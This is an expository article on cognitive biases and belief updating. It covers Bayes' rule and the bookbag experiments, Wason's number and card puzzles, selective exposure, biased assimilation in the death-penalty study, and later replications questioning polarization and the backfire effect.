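# Cognitive Biases and How Beliefs Depend on What People Have Been Exposed To

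## What counts as a cognitive bias?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard of good reasoning. Psychologists have catalogued many since the early 1970s. The ones most relevant to belief concern how people handle evidence. Confirmation bias is the umbrella term for people's tendency to search for, judge and remember evidence in ways that protect what they already think. Two related biases are motivated reasoning, in which people reason toward a conclusion they want, and belief perseverance, in which someone keeps a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. People also disagree because they have seen different evidence. They grow up in different places, know different people and read different things, so two careful reasoners can reach different conclusions.

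In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2018) defines a bias as a systematic gap between the average judgment of a person or group and "a true value or norm". A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning is biased, while one that reads a little high some days and a little low on others has only random error, which averages out. Sometimes researchers can compare a judgment with a true value, such as the number of Americans who die of botulism in a year. Often there is no true value, as with how confident a juror should be after hearing two witnesses. Researchers then have to compare the juror's confidence with a rule of logic or probability, and whether they are right to call it biased depends on whether that rule is a sound standard.

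The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman did most to launch the modern study of biases. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described three heuristics, or mental shortcuts for judging chances and quantities. People using representativeness judge whether something belongs to a class by how much it resembles a typical member. People using availability judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People using adjustment from an anchor start from whatever number is at hand and move away from it. Tversky and Kahneman thought these shortcuts save effort and usually work, but lead to predictable errors. They gave the example of judging distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This generally works because distant things look blurrier, but people overestimate distances on hazy days, when everything looks blurred. Tversky and Kahneman expect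 people to underestimate distances on very clear days.

Gigerenzer accepts that people make mistakes, but he argues that researchers often judge them against the wrong rule. His clearest example involves coin flips. Most people think heads-heads-tails (HHT) is a more likely run than three heads (HHH). Kahneman and Tversky counted this as a fallacy, since in three flips of a fair coin each run has a probability of one in eight. But suppose someone flips the coin four times and looks for either run anywhere in the sequence. Of the 16 equally likely sequences, four contain HHT and only three contain HHH, because a sequence of four heads contains HHH twice. The gap is wider for longer runs. In 20 flips, the chance of seeing HHHH at least once is about 50%, while the chance of seeing HHHT is about 75%. People normally watch more flips than the length of the pattern they have in mind, so the intuition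 fits their experience. Gigerenzer agrees, however, that someone who has just seen three heads and now expects tails is wrong.

A similar dispute arose over the Linda problem, the best known in the field. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda in a way that suggested she was a feminist, and most people then judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, points out that the error largely disappears when experimenters ask how many out of 100 people like Linda fit each description. In ordinary speech "probable" can mean "plausible", and he thinks many people judged plausibility instead. When Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer in 1996, they said the flaw lay in people's judgments, not in the norm, and accused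 him of "normative agnosticism". Gigerenzer is a party to this dispute, and his history of it reflects his side. Still, the coin example is plain arithmetic, and it shows that anyone who alleges a bias has to establish which standard people violated and whether that standard fits the question they thought they were answering.

### Bayes' rule and the bookbag

For beliefs about matters of fact, the usual standard is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far new evidence should move an opinion. Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer, in *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs*, explain it with the example of judging from a wet pavement whether it rained last night. The answer depends on the prior, which is how likely rain was before anyone looked at the ground. The prior is lower in a desert than in a forest. The answer also depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable wet ground is if it rained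 than if it did not. If a neighbour waters the lawn every evening, the ground would be wet either way, so the wet pavement is only weak evidence of rain. The probability after taking the evidence into account is the posterior.

The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 75% becomes odds of 3 to 1. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. The probability of H given E is P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), and the probability that H is false given E is P(E|not H) × P(not H) / P(E). Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves the form that Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* uses:

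posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a disease affects one person in ten, and a test detects 90% of the sick but also flags 10% of the healthy. The prior odds of being sick are 1 to 9. A positive result is nine times as probable in a sick person as in a healthy one, so the posterior odds are 1 to 1, a 50% chance of being sick. Most people cannot work this out from the percentages. They do far better with counts: of 100 people, 10 are sick and nine of them test positive, while nine of the 90 healthy people also test positive. In one study that Gigerenzer cites, a two-hour course in this way of counting raised students' rate of correct answers from 10% to 90%, and the rate held three months later. This suggests that at least some of the failure comes from how the problem is presented.

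In the 1960s, the American psychologist Ward Edwards measured how closely people follow Bayes' rule when they have no stake in the answer. His standard experiment used two bags of poker chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue chips, the other with 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew 12 chips, putting each back before drawing the next. Eight were red and four were blue. Participants then estimated the probability that it was the mostly red bag.

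The prior odds are 1 to 1. Each red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the red bag as from the blue one, and each blue chip is 3/7 times as probable. Each blue chip therefore cancels a red one, which leaves four red chips and a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. Odds of 30 to 1 are a probability of about 97%, but most people in the experiments answered about 70%.

That is the right answer after a single red chip. People moved in the correct direction but stopped well short, as though a surplus of four red chips had been a surplus of one. Edwards's 1968 essay *Conservatism in human information processing* gave a rule of thumb that it takes two to five observations to change a person's mind as much as one observation should. He called this conservatism, in a sense unrelated to politics. He thought the main cause was that people understand well enough what each chip means by itself but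 are bad at combining the chips.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

For decades most researchers took conservatism, or under-reaction to evidence, to be the normal human error. In his review *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, the economist Daniel Benjamin (2018) concluded that under-reaction was by far more common than over-reaction. But nearly all the experiments had used fairly strong evidence. Benjamin's survey lists more than 500 experimental conditions of the simple two-bag kind, and in every one a single draw pointed to the right answer at least 60% of the time. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, had already found that conservatism shrank as each chip drawn became less informative.

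Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler (2025) tested weak evidence more thoroughly in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In their main experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks, green or purple, which were equally likely to be chosen. The share of diamonds in one deck equaled the share of spades in the other. The researchers varied these shares between rounds to produce 16 strengths of evidence, and in each round they asked for the probability that the card had come from the green deck.

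When a card pointed to the right deck less than 60% of the time, people over-reacted. With the weakest cards, they answered as if the evidence were twice its actual strength. When a card pointed to the right deck more than two-thirds of the time, they under-reacted, just as Edwards had found. The switch came at about 64%. Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers. If S is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people behave as though that logarithm were about 0.88 × S^0.76. On this curve, a card that should move someone from 50% to 55% moves them to about 56.5%, while one that should move them to 90% moves them only to about 83%.

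Their explanation is that people can tell which way a piece of evidence points but are unsure how strongly, so they adjust their estimate of its strength towards the strength they are used to. This makes them overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. If this is right, the bias results from random error, because the adjustment is sensible when impressions are imprecise. Consistent with this, people who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking made smaller errors in both directions, as did everyone after some practice. Edwards's explanation cannot fully account for under-reaction, because people under-reacted to a single strong card, where there is nothing to combine. But he was right that combining evidence matters, since people gave the evidence still less weight when they saw three cards at once.

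The same misjudgment affected how much evidence people bought. When they could buy up to three cards, most bought at least one when the evidence was too weak to be worth the price, and 81% bought too few when it was strong.

Card games differ from ordinary life, so Augenblick and colleagues also studied more than five million transactions on a sports prediction market and four million daily prices of stock-index options. Nobody knows the correct belief in such a market, but it is possible to test whether beliefs move by the right amount. Uncertainty can be measured as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome. If someone follows Bayes' rule, the squared changes in their belief will, on average, add up to the fall in uncertainty. A belief that starts at 50% and ends in certainty should therefore accumulate squared changes of 0.25 on average, however many steps it takes. Far from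 the final result, when each day's news carries little information, the beliefs implied by prices moved more than Bayes' rule predicts. In the last two weeks of an options contract, they moved by the right amount or too little. Prices also reflect investors' attitudes to risk, so they measure belief imperfectly, but the pattern matches the laboratory one.

Whether people over-react or under-react to evidence depends on more than its strength. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and two kinds of question. Participants under-reacted when inferring a hidden fact, such as whether a company is sound, and over-reacted when forecasting an outcome, such as its next results. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, argue that people first simplify a situation and then weigh it imprecisely,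 and expect over-reaction where the situation is complex. It would therefore be a mistake to describe people in general as too stubborn or too easily swayed, since the same person can make too much of an anecdote and too little of a large, careful study.

### Where a belief can go wrong

Edwards's subjects were given the evidence and only had to weigh it. Outside the laboratory, people can go wrong in more ways, which the bookbag experiment can be adapted to show. Suppose that someone else draws the chips and passes on only the red ones. The person receiving them will become sure of the red bag even if their arithmetic is correct, because they never see the blue chips. People who can choose where to look may also go only where they expect to find red chips. When weighing the evidence, a person who favours the red bag might dismiss a blue chip as a fluke. Finally, if the experimenter admits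 that half the chips came from some other bag, people's confidence ought to drop, but it may not.

Psychologists also sort biases by their source. A "cold" bias comes from the way the mind processes information, and a "hot" one from what a person wishes were true. Misjudging a distance in fog is cold, since the walker has no stake in where the hill is. So is answering 70% about a bag of chips. A smoker who finds many faults in a study of lung cancer, but would have accepted a similar study of something else, looks hot. The two can produce identical behaviour, which makes them hard to tell apart. A football fan who thinks referees cheat his team may want to believe it, or may remember the bad calls against his own side better because he was watching more closely. Sommer and colleagues recall an old argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross that researchers should hesitate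 to attribute an error to motives when ordinary intellectual limits would explain it.

Two people can disagree sharply without either making a mistake. Suppose Ines and Paul draw separately from the same bag, which happens to be the mostly red one. Ines draws 12 chips, gets eight red and four blue, and correctly concludes that the bag is 97% likely to be the red one. Paul draws only four chips and gets one red and three blue, which happens about once in 13 tries with this bag. His odds for the red bag are (3/7) squared, or 9 to 49, so he correctly puts its chance at about 16%. If they combine their draws, they have nine red chips and seven blue, and both should put the chance of the red bag at 84%.

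Sommer and colleagues describe two people whose minds work in exactly the same way. One receives accurate information about some question and the other receives propaganda, and both become confident in what they believe. When they later meet contrary claims, each looks for arguments to defend their belief, with good reason to expect that such arguments exist, and they disagree as much as before. Someone who knows the truth will say that the second person fell for lies and then rationalised, although the difference between the two is what they were told.

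This way of thinking can be pushed too far, since almost any belief looks reasonable given a suitable history. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a standard that counts everyone as rational would hardly be worth having. They propose judging people's reasoning against what they know and are capable of, and treating their ignorance as a separate failing that teaching might correct.

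## Do people look mainly for evidence that agrees with them?

The claim that people look mainly where they expect to find support goes back largely to a number puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in London.

### Wason's number puzzle

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, tested 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time. He told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them after every set whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they got it wrong, he said so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

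The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right on their first try, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was numbers going up by twos.

One first-year student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. Wason told her that each set fit his rule, and she announced that each number was two more than the last. When he said this was wrong, she tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. That was also wrong. After 3, 10, 17 and 0, 3, 6 she announced that the gaps were equal, which for rising numbers is the same as her previous rule. She announced one more wrong rule before she tried 1, 4, 9 and found the right one. Three students reworded a rejected rule without testing any new numbers. Wason compared this to magic, where people blame a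 failed spell on the way someone pronounced it.

The six students who succeeded at once had tried eight sets of numbers on average, while the 22 who went wrong had tried fewer than four. The six also more often tried numbers that contradicted the reasons they had written down. Wason's index of this averaged 1.79 for them and 0.24 for the others. He concluded that very few intelligent young adults test their beliefs unprompted.

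His own data qualify this slightly. Of the 13 students who announced just one wrong rule, ten got it right on the next attempt, so learning that another answer was possible was enough for them. Students in a 1989 set of experiments, *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, consistently tried to disprove a hypothesis when they only had to assess it, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with it. People seem able to look for counterexamples, but may not do so while they are still trying to come up with a hypothesis.

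### When testing for a "yes" works

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha thought that psychologists had drawn the wrong lesson from the puzzle. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987) distinguishes testing a case where the hypothesis predicts "no" from testing a case that is likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, which Wason's design does not separate. People tend to test cases where their hypothesis predicts that something will happen, a habit Klayman and Ha call the positive test strategy. Whether this is a good way to find one's mistakes depends on how the guess overlaps with the truth.

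Suppose a forest has 100 kinds of mushroom, and a forager guesses that the poisonous kinds are the ones with red caps. She can send a laboratory a red-capped kind, which is a positive test, or another kind, which is a negative test. A positive test refutes her guess if the mushroom is harmless, and a negative test refutes it if the mushroom is poisonous.

| Poisonous kinds | Red-capped kinds | Kinds that are both | Chance that a positive test refutes the guess | Chance that a negative test refutes the guess |
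|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 in 10 | 4 in 90 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 in 90 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 30 in 40 | 0 |

In the top row the guess is partly right and about the right size. Four of the 10 red-capped kinds are harmless and four of the 90 other kinds are poisonous, so the positive test is nine times as likely to find a mistake. In general, if a share p of all cases has the property and the guess picks out the same share, the positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute the guess, however much the two overlap. Positive tests therefore do better whenever fewer than half the cases have the property. Klayman and Ha think this is usually so, since people mostly ask about unusual things, such as which patients have schizophrenia or which stars have planets.

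The middle row has the same structure as Wason's puzzle. Every red-capped mushroom is poisonous, but so are many others, just as every set of numbers going up by twos is increasing, but so are many other sets. If the forager tests only red caps, she will never discover that her guess is too narrow. Wason deliberately chose a rule like this. In the bottom row the guess is too broad, and a person who made only negative tests would never discover the mistake.

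The choice of test also depends on which mistake would do more harm. Someone about to eat the mushrooms should worry more about poisonous kinds that the guess misses, which a negative test can find. Checking the colour of kinds already known to be poisonous would be better still, since four out of ten in the top row would not be red. Klayman and Ha count this as a positive test too, because it starts from cases that have the property.

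Klayman and Ha describe a rule of thumb, not a strategy that people reason out. It generally works well, and people keep using it where it works badly. An experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, which Klayman and Ha discuss, fits this account. The experimenters kept Wason's rule but called increasing sets "DAX" and all other sets "MED", instead of telling people whether their numbers fit. Many more people solved the puzzle, even though they made fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for positive examples of both.

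### The four cards

Wason's other famous puzzle, the selection task, has raised even more doubt about human rationality. People see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, so the answer is A and 7. In an early tally by Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, 4% of people chose exactly those two cards, 46% chose A and 2, and 33% chose A alone. Turning over the 2 looks like a search for agreement, because a vowel on the back would fit the rule and a consonant would not break it.

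Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (1994) that choosing the 2 is often sensible. Their example is a test of whether eating tripe makes people sick. The four cards become four people: one who has eaten tripe, one who has not, one who feels sick and one who feels well. The investigator wants to know whether everyone who eats tripe gets sick or tripe makes no difference.

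Suppose that 100 people in 1,000 eat tripe, and that one in ten of the others is sick anyway. If tripe always makes people sick, 190 people are sick and 100 of them, or 53%, have eaten tripe. If it makes no difference, 100 people are sick and 10% of them have eaten it. Finding that a sick person has eaten tripe is therefore strong evidence that tripe is to blame. Finding that a well person has eaten it would prove that tripe does not always make people sick. But under either hypothesis, at least nine in ten well people will say they have not eaten tripe, so that answer is very weak evidence.

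Oaksford and Chater measure the value of a question by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty, in bits. If both hypotheses start equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty to remove. With the numbers above, their formula gives 0.76 bits for asking the tripe eater, 0.16 for the sick person, 0.05 for the well person and 0 for the person who avoids tripe. This ranking depends on tripe eating and sickness being rare. If half of all people ate tripe and half of the rest were sick, the formula would give 0.31 bits for the well person and 0.02 for the sick person.

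People choose the cards in the same order. Oaksford and Chater pooled 34 versions of the task with 845 participants, and found that on average 89% chose the A, 62% the 2, 25% the 7 and 16% the K. This is only modest support for the model, because they assumed that the properties in the rule are rare in order to put the 2 ahead of the 7. A better test is to change the rule so that one of the properties is common. When the rule is "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 2 on the other", nearly any number satisfies the second half. The model then favours turning over the 2, which is now also the logically correct choice. In the studies that Oaksford and Chater reviewed, about three times as many people chose the 2 as chose a number such as 7. A simpler explanation, however, is that people pick whatever cards the rule mentions.

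Whether it is useful to turn over the 2 also depends on what the rule covers. If it covers only the four cards on the table, turning over the 2 is useless, since nothing on its back could make the rule false. The defence works if people treat the cards as a sample from a larger set, as they would when asking about tripe. Oaksford and Chater later revised the model to answer critics, in *Optimal data selection*, and argued that some version of it still explains the task best. People do much better when the rule is familiar. When told that beer drinkers must be over 19, they are far more likely to check the beer drinker and the person under 19.

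### Interviewing a supposed introvert

Unlike numbers and cards, people may change when they are asked questions. In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) asked 58 women to test either whether a stranger was an extravert or whether she was an introvert. Each woman chose 12 interview questions from a list of 26. Eleven of the 26 were questions people would normally ask someone they already knew to be an extravert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Ten suited a known introvert, such as "What factors make it hard for you to really open up to people?" The women testing for extraversion chose more of the extravert questions, and those testing for introversion chose more of the introvert ones.

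In a follow-up, 40 pairs of students actually held the interviews. Twelve judges, who did not know the purpose of the study, heard only the answers. They rated the people whom interviewers had tested for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than the others. The questions had drawn out the behaviour the interviewers were looking for.

Snyder and Swann then tried to eliminate the effect. They told some women that only 7 of the 30 members of the stranger's sorority were extraverts, and told others that 23 were. Both groups chose much the same questions. Offering $25 for the most revealing list of questions made no difference either, and only two women in that experiment chose equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions.

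Critics objected that the researchers had written the questions, and that a person who must choose from a list of leading questions will ask leading questions. Almost anyone can say how they would liven up a party, so introverts and extraverts are about equally likely to give such an answer, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argued that such questions can also mislead listeners, because people assume that the questioner had some grounds for asking. According to Klayman and Ha, the mistake here was treating an uninformative question as informative, not testing for a "yes".

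Swann and Giuliano (1987), in *Confirmatory Search Strategies in Social Interaction*, addressed the objection by having 49 students write their own questions. Students testing for extraversion wrote an average of 3.5 questions that an extravert would answer "yes" to and 0.5 that an introvert would. Students testing for introversion wrote 2.3 of the extravert questions and 0.8 of the introvert ones. The hypothesis affected the questions they wrote, but even the students testing for introversion asked mostly about extraversion. No student wrote questions as loaded as those on the original list. They asked questions such as "Would you be inclined to liven things up at a party?", which a shy person can simply answer "no" to.

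In a second experiment, Swann and Giuliano told students that a personality test had identified the stranger as an extravert or an introvert. Students who believed the test was very accurate preferred questions that took the result for granted, but those who heard it was wrong almost as often as right showed no such preference. Leading questions are therefore mostly a risk for people who think they already know the answer, such as an interviewer who has read a damning reference.

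### Choosing what to read

A student who tests "going up by twos" has no particular fondness for that rule, but a wish to be right may play a part in selective exposure, which is choosing information that agrees with one's views over information that does not. The main review, *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín, Eagly and colleagues, 2009), combined 91 studies with nearly 8,000 participants, who could choose between material that supported their attitudes, beliefs or behaviour and material that challenged them. On average, people preferred the supporting material by 0.36 of a standard deviation, a small to moderate difference.

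The preference for agreeing evidence was stronger among closed-minded people, and when a view was tied to people's values or held with conviction. It was weaker when people felt confident that they were right, which suggests that people sought agreement partly for reassurance. It reversed when opposing information was useful for a goal people had. For instance, a student preparing for a debate has good reason to read the other side.

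Such choices need not be foolish. If a reader trusts some newspapers more than others because they have been right before, as far as he can tell, he will end up reading papers that agree with him. That explanation fits less well with an experiment by Westerwick and colleagues, described in Hyland and Albarracin's *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025), in which people spent longer on political material that matched their views whether or not the source was a good one. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general defence. In its mathematical model, a person who wants to minimise the chance of error does best with a neutral source when undecided, and with one that leans further towards their view as they grow more confident. The model borrows its rules of probability from quantum theory, and Brody and colleagues did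 not test it on people, so it is weak support for the habits of real newspaper readers.

Laboratory choices are also a poor guide to how much one-sided news people get, which researchers can now measure directly by recording what people read and watch. Andrew Guess (2021), in *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, used records of Americans' web browsing and found that most people, on the left and the right, had fairly moderate media diets. The diets of Democrats and Republicans overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and about 50% in 2016. A small group of partisans made a disproportionate share of the visits to slanted sites.

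Television news audiences are more politically divided than online ones. Muise, Hosseinmardi, Howland and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, analysed what Americans watched and browsed from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that 17% of Americans had a politically segregated news diet on television, against about 4% online, and that television viewers were several times more likely than online audiences to keep the same partisan diet from one month to the next.

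González-Bailón, Lazer, Barberá and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook*, studied 208 million American Facebook users around the 2020 election. Liberals and conservatives saw quite different political news. The gap was smallest among the stories users could have seen, wider among those that appeared in their feeds, and widest among those they clicked on or shared. Friends and algorithms therefore did some of the sorting before users chose what to click on or share, and those choices added to it.

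It is well established that people mildly prefer material that agrees with them, but only a committed minority act on this preference heavily. It is therefore too strong to say that most people avoid opposing evidence. People more commonly test a guess by asking questions they expect to be answered "yes" if the guess is true. This is often efficient, but it fails when the guess is too narrow, and a question that would get the same answer whether or not the guess was true is still a bad test.

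## Do people judge evidence by whether it agrees with them?

The best-known experiment on how people judge the evidence they encounter is about the death penalty.

### Two invented studies

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 who had strong and consistent views. Half favored the death penalty and believed it deterred murder, while the other half opposed it and doubted that it did. Both groups thought the research supported their view.

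Each student read about two studies that the psychologists had made up. One compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared ten pairs of neighbouring states, where only one state in each pair had the death penalty. One study found that the death penalty reduced murder, and the other found the opposite. Lord and colleagues varied which method went with which finding, so the same method supported the death penalty for some students and counted against it for others.

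The students first read a card that gave only a study's result, and marked on a scale from −8 to +8 how far it had changed their views. Then they read how the researchers had done the study, what critics had said and how the researchers had replied. They rated how well done and how convincing the study was, explained their answers in writing, and marked again how far their views had changed. They then did the same for the second study. These were the average answers:

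| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done was the study that found deterrence? | +1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done was the study that found the opposite? | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | +1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing was the study that found the opposite? | −1.8 | +0.1 |
| How far did both studies together change your support for the death penalty? | +1.5 | −1.7 |

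Supporters rated the study that found a deterrent effect as better done than the other study, by 3.1 points. Opponents gave both studies low ratings, but rated the one on their side 1.8 points higher. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, the tendency to rate evidence as better or more convincing when it agrees with one's prior view.

The students also reported polarization, meaning that their views had moved further apart. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty and opponents said they had become less so. Straight after reading each result card, however, both groups said they had moved towards its finding. Supporters reported moving up 1.3 points after the deterrence result and down 0.7 after the other, while opponents reported moving up 0.4 and down 0.9. Each group did not report that both studies had strengthened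 its own view until it had read the methods and criticisms.

Lord and colleagues concluded that people take evidence that supports their beliefs "at face value" and critically examine evidence that contradicts those beliefs. Some extra skepticism is reasonable, since a person with good grounds for a belief also has reason to doubt a study that contradicts it. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that beliefs can polarize even when people judge evidence without bias.

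### Arguments with a right answer

In logic, people have no such excuse. Whether an argument is valid depends on whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and it makes no difference whether the conclusion is true. Compare these two arguments:

- All birds lay eggs. Ducks lay eggs. Therefore ducks are birds.
- All birds lay eggs. Crocodiles lay eggs. Therefore crocodiles are birds.

The arguments "All birds lay eggs, and ducks lay eggs, so ducks are birds" and "All birds lay eggs, and crocodiles lay eggs, so crocodiles are birds" have the same form. Both are invalid, because the first premise doesn't rule out other animals laying eggs. Nearly everyone sees this in the argument about crocodiles, but many people accept the one about ducks because they already know that ducks are birds. This tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable is called belief bias.

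In experiments from the early 1980s, the British psychologist Jonathan Evans and two colleagues asked people to judge similar arguments. People accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of the invalid ones with unbelievable conclusions. They accepted 89% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. People did pay attention to logic, since they accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones in both cases, but believability also made a large difference.

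It makes sense to look harder at an argument with an absurd conclusion, since either a premise or the reasoning must be wrong. The mistake is to stop checking when the conclusion is agreeable, as the Stanford students seem to have done with the study they liked.

### Did the students really move apart?

Later researchers have confirmed that people rate evidence in this biased way, but they have found much less support for polarization. Two flaws in the original experiment help explain why.

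First, Lord and colleagues asked the students to estimate how much their own opinions had changed, instead of comparing their opinions before and after. In *Americans Can Imagine Changing Partisan Affiliation*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2025) call the problem with such estimates "response substitution", in which people answer a different question from the one the researcher asked. A student who still supports the death penalty after reading two studies may mark "more in favour" just to show which side she is on.

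In four studies using essays on two controversial issues, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, and people who showed more of it also reported more change in their attitudes. But when researchers have measured people's opinions before and after reading the evidence, no repeat of the experiment has found polarization on average. A few individuals do become more extreme. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that this was "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence, and distinguished it from a neutral person coming to hold a moderate view.

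The second flaw is that all 48 students saw the same pair of studies. Without a group that saw different evidence, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the evidence from other causes. Spending the session thinking and writing about a subject on which they already had strong opinions might have hardened the students' views whatever they read.

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), the political scientists Guess and Coppock addressed both flaws. They first repeated the original procedure online with 118 people, as described in the appendix. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study on their side as better done than the opposing study by 3.2 points, and opponents rated theirs as better done by 2.8. Supporters said they had moved 2.6 points in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 3.1 points against it. The ratings were much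 like those of 1979, but the reported shifts were nearly twice as large as they were then, perhaps because people answered with an online slider instead of on paper.

Those 118 people were one of six groups in a larger experiment. Each group read two randomly assigned studies. Some read two that found deterrence, others two that found the opposite, and others a mixture that could include inconclusive studies. Guess and Coppock measured everyone's views on a seven-point scale before and after. The experiment had 686 participants, according to the *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects several slips in the article without changing its conclusions.

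Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both moved towards whatever evidence they received on whether it reduces crime. Belief in deterrence ended up about one point higher among people who read two studies in favour of it than among those who read two against it, and the difference was nearly the same for both groups. Unwelcome studies moved people more than welcome ones. Each study against deterrence lowered supporters' belief in it by 0.36 of a point, while each study in favour raised it by 0.12. For opponents, each study in favour raised belief by 0.31 and each study against lowered it by 0.20. This may be partly because people near the end of a scale have little room to move further towards it.

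Support for the death penalty itself moved less. Reading two favourable studies rather than two unfavourable ones made a difference of 0.68 of a point for supporters and 0.23 for opponents, and the difference for opponents was too small to distinguish from chance. That is not surprising, since someone can think executions are wrong even if they prevent murders.

Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments. In one, 2,122 Americans answered questions about gun control in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Some saw invented research in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and injuries, and others saw the reverse. Opinions on particular policies hardly changed. But among people who favoured stricter laws, the evidence against those laws lowered support by about eight percentage points.

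In the other experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. People who wanted a higher minimum wage lowered their preferred figure by $1.70 an hour if both videos argued against an increase, compared with similar people who saw one video from each side. People who opposed an increase raised theirs by about $0.60 if both videos argued for it, though that estimate is less certain.

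Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 effects that Guess and Coppock estimated were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of them were statistically significant. In the two experiments with a follow-up, the effects were somewhat smaller but still present at least ten days later.

Averages can hide a minority who moved in the opposite direction. If many people had done so, opinions should have become more spread out among those who saw evidence. This happened in only one comparison in the minimum wage experiment, and not with gun control or the death penalty. Even in that comparison, opinions could have spread out because people all moved in the same direction by different amounts. Guess and Coppock note that reading a dry summary of research is calmer than arguing with an opponent, and they do not rule out that evidence could drive people apart in a hostile dispute.

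### The backfire effect

In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported what they called a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to correct.

In a study in the autumn of 2005, 130 undergraduates read a mock news story about a campaign speech in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. Some students' stories included a correction saying that an official inquiry had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them. The students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read the story without the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. Among the other 97 students, the correction lowered agreement from 22%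 to 13%.

The next spring, Nyhan and Reifler tested a correction to Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue. Among 60 conservatives, 36% of those who did not see the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 67% of those who did. Nyhan and Reifler also tested a correction to leading Democrats' claim that Bush had banned stem cell research. He had only limited federal funding for it. This correction reduced belief in the claim among conservatives and moderates but made little difference to liberals.

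These results were fragile. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment with simpler wording, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons. The first experiment had 33 conservatives, split between two stories, so a few answers made the difference between 32% and 64%.

The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. In an early version of their work, reported by the American journalism institute Poynter (2016), they showed 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraq's weapons backfired, and it stopped backfiring when they simplified the wording. They eventually tested 52 topics on more than 10,000 people and found no backfire. According to *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, corrections significantly improved the accuracy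 of liberals' beliefs on 85% of the issues, moderates' on 96% and conservatives' on 83%.

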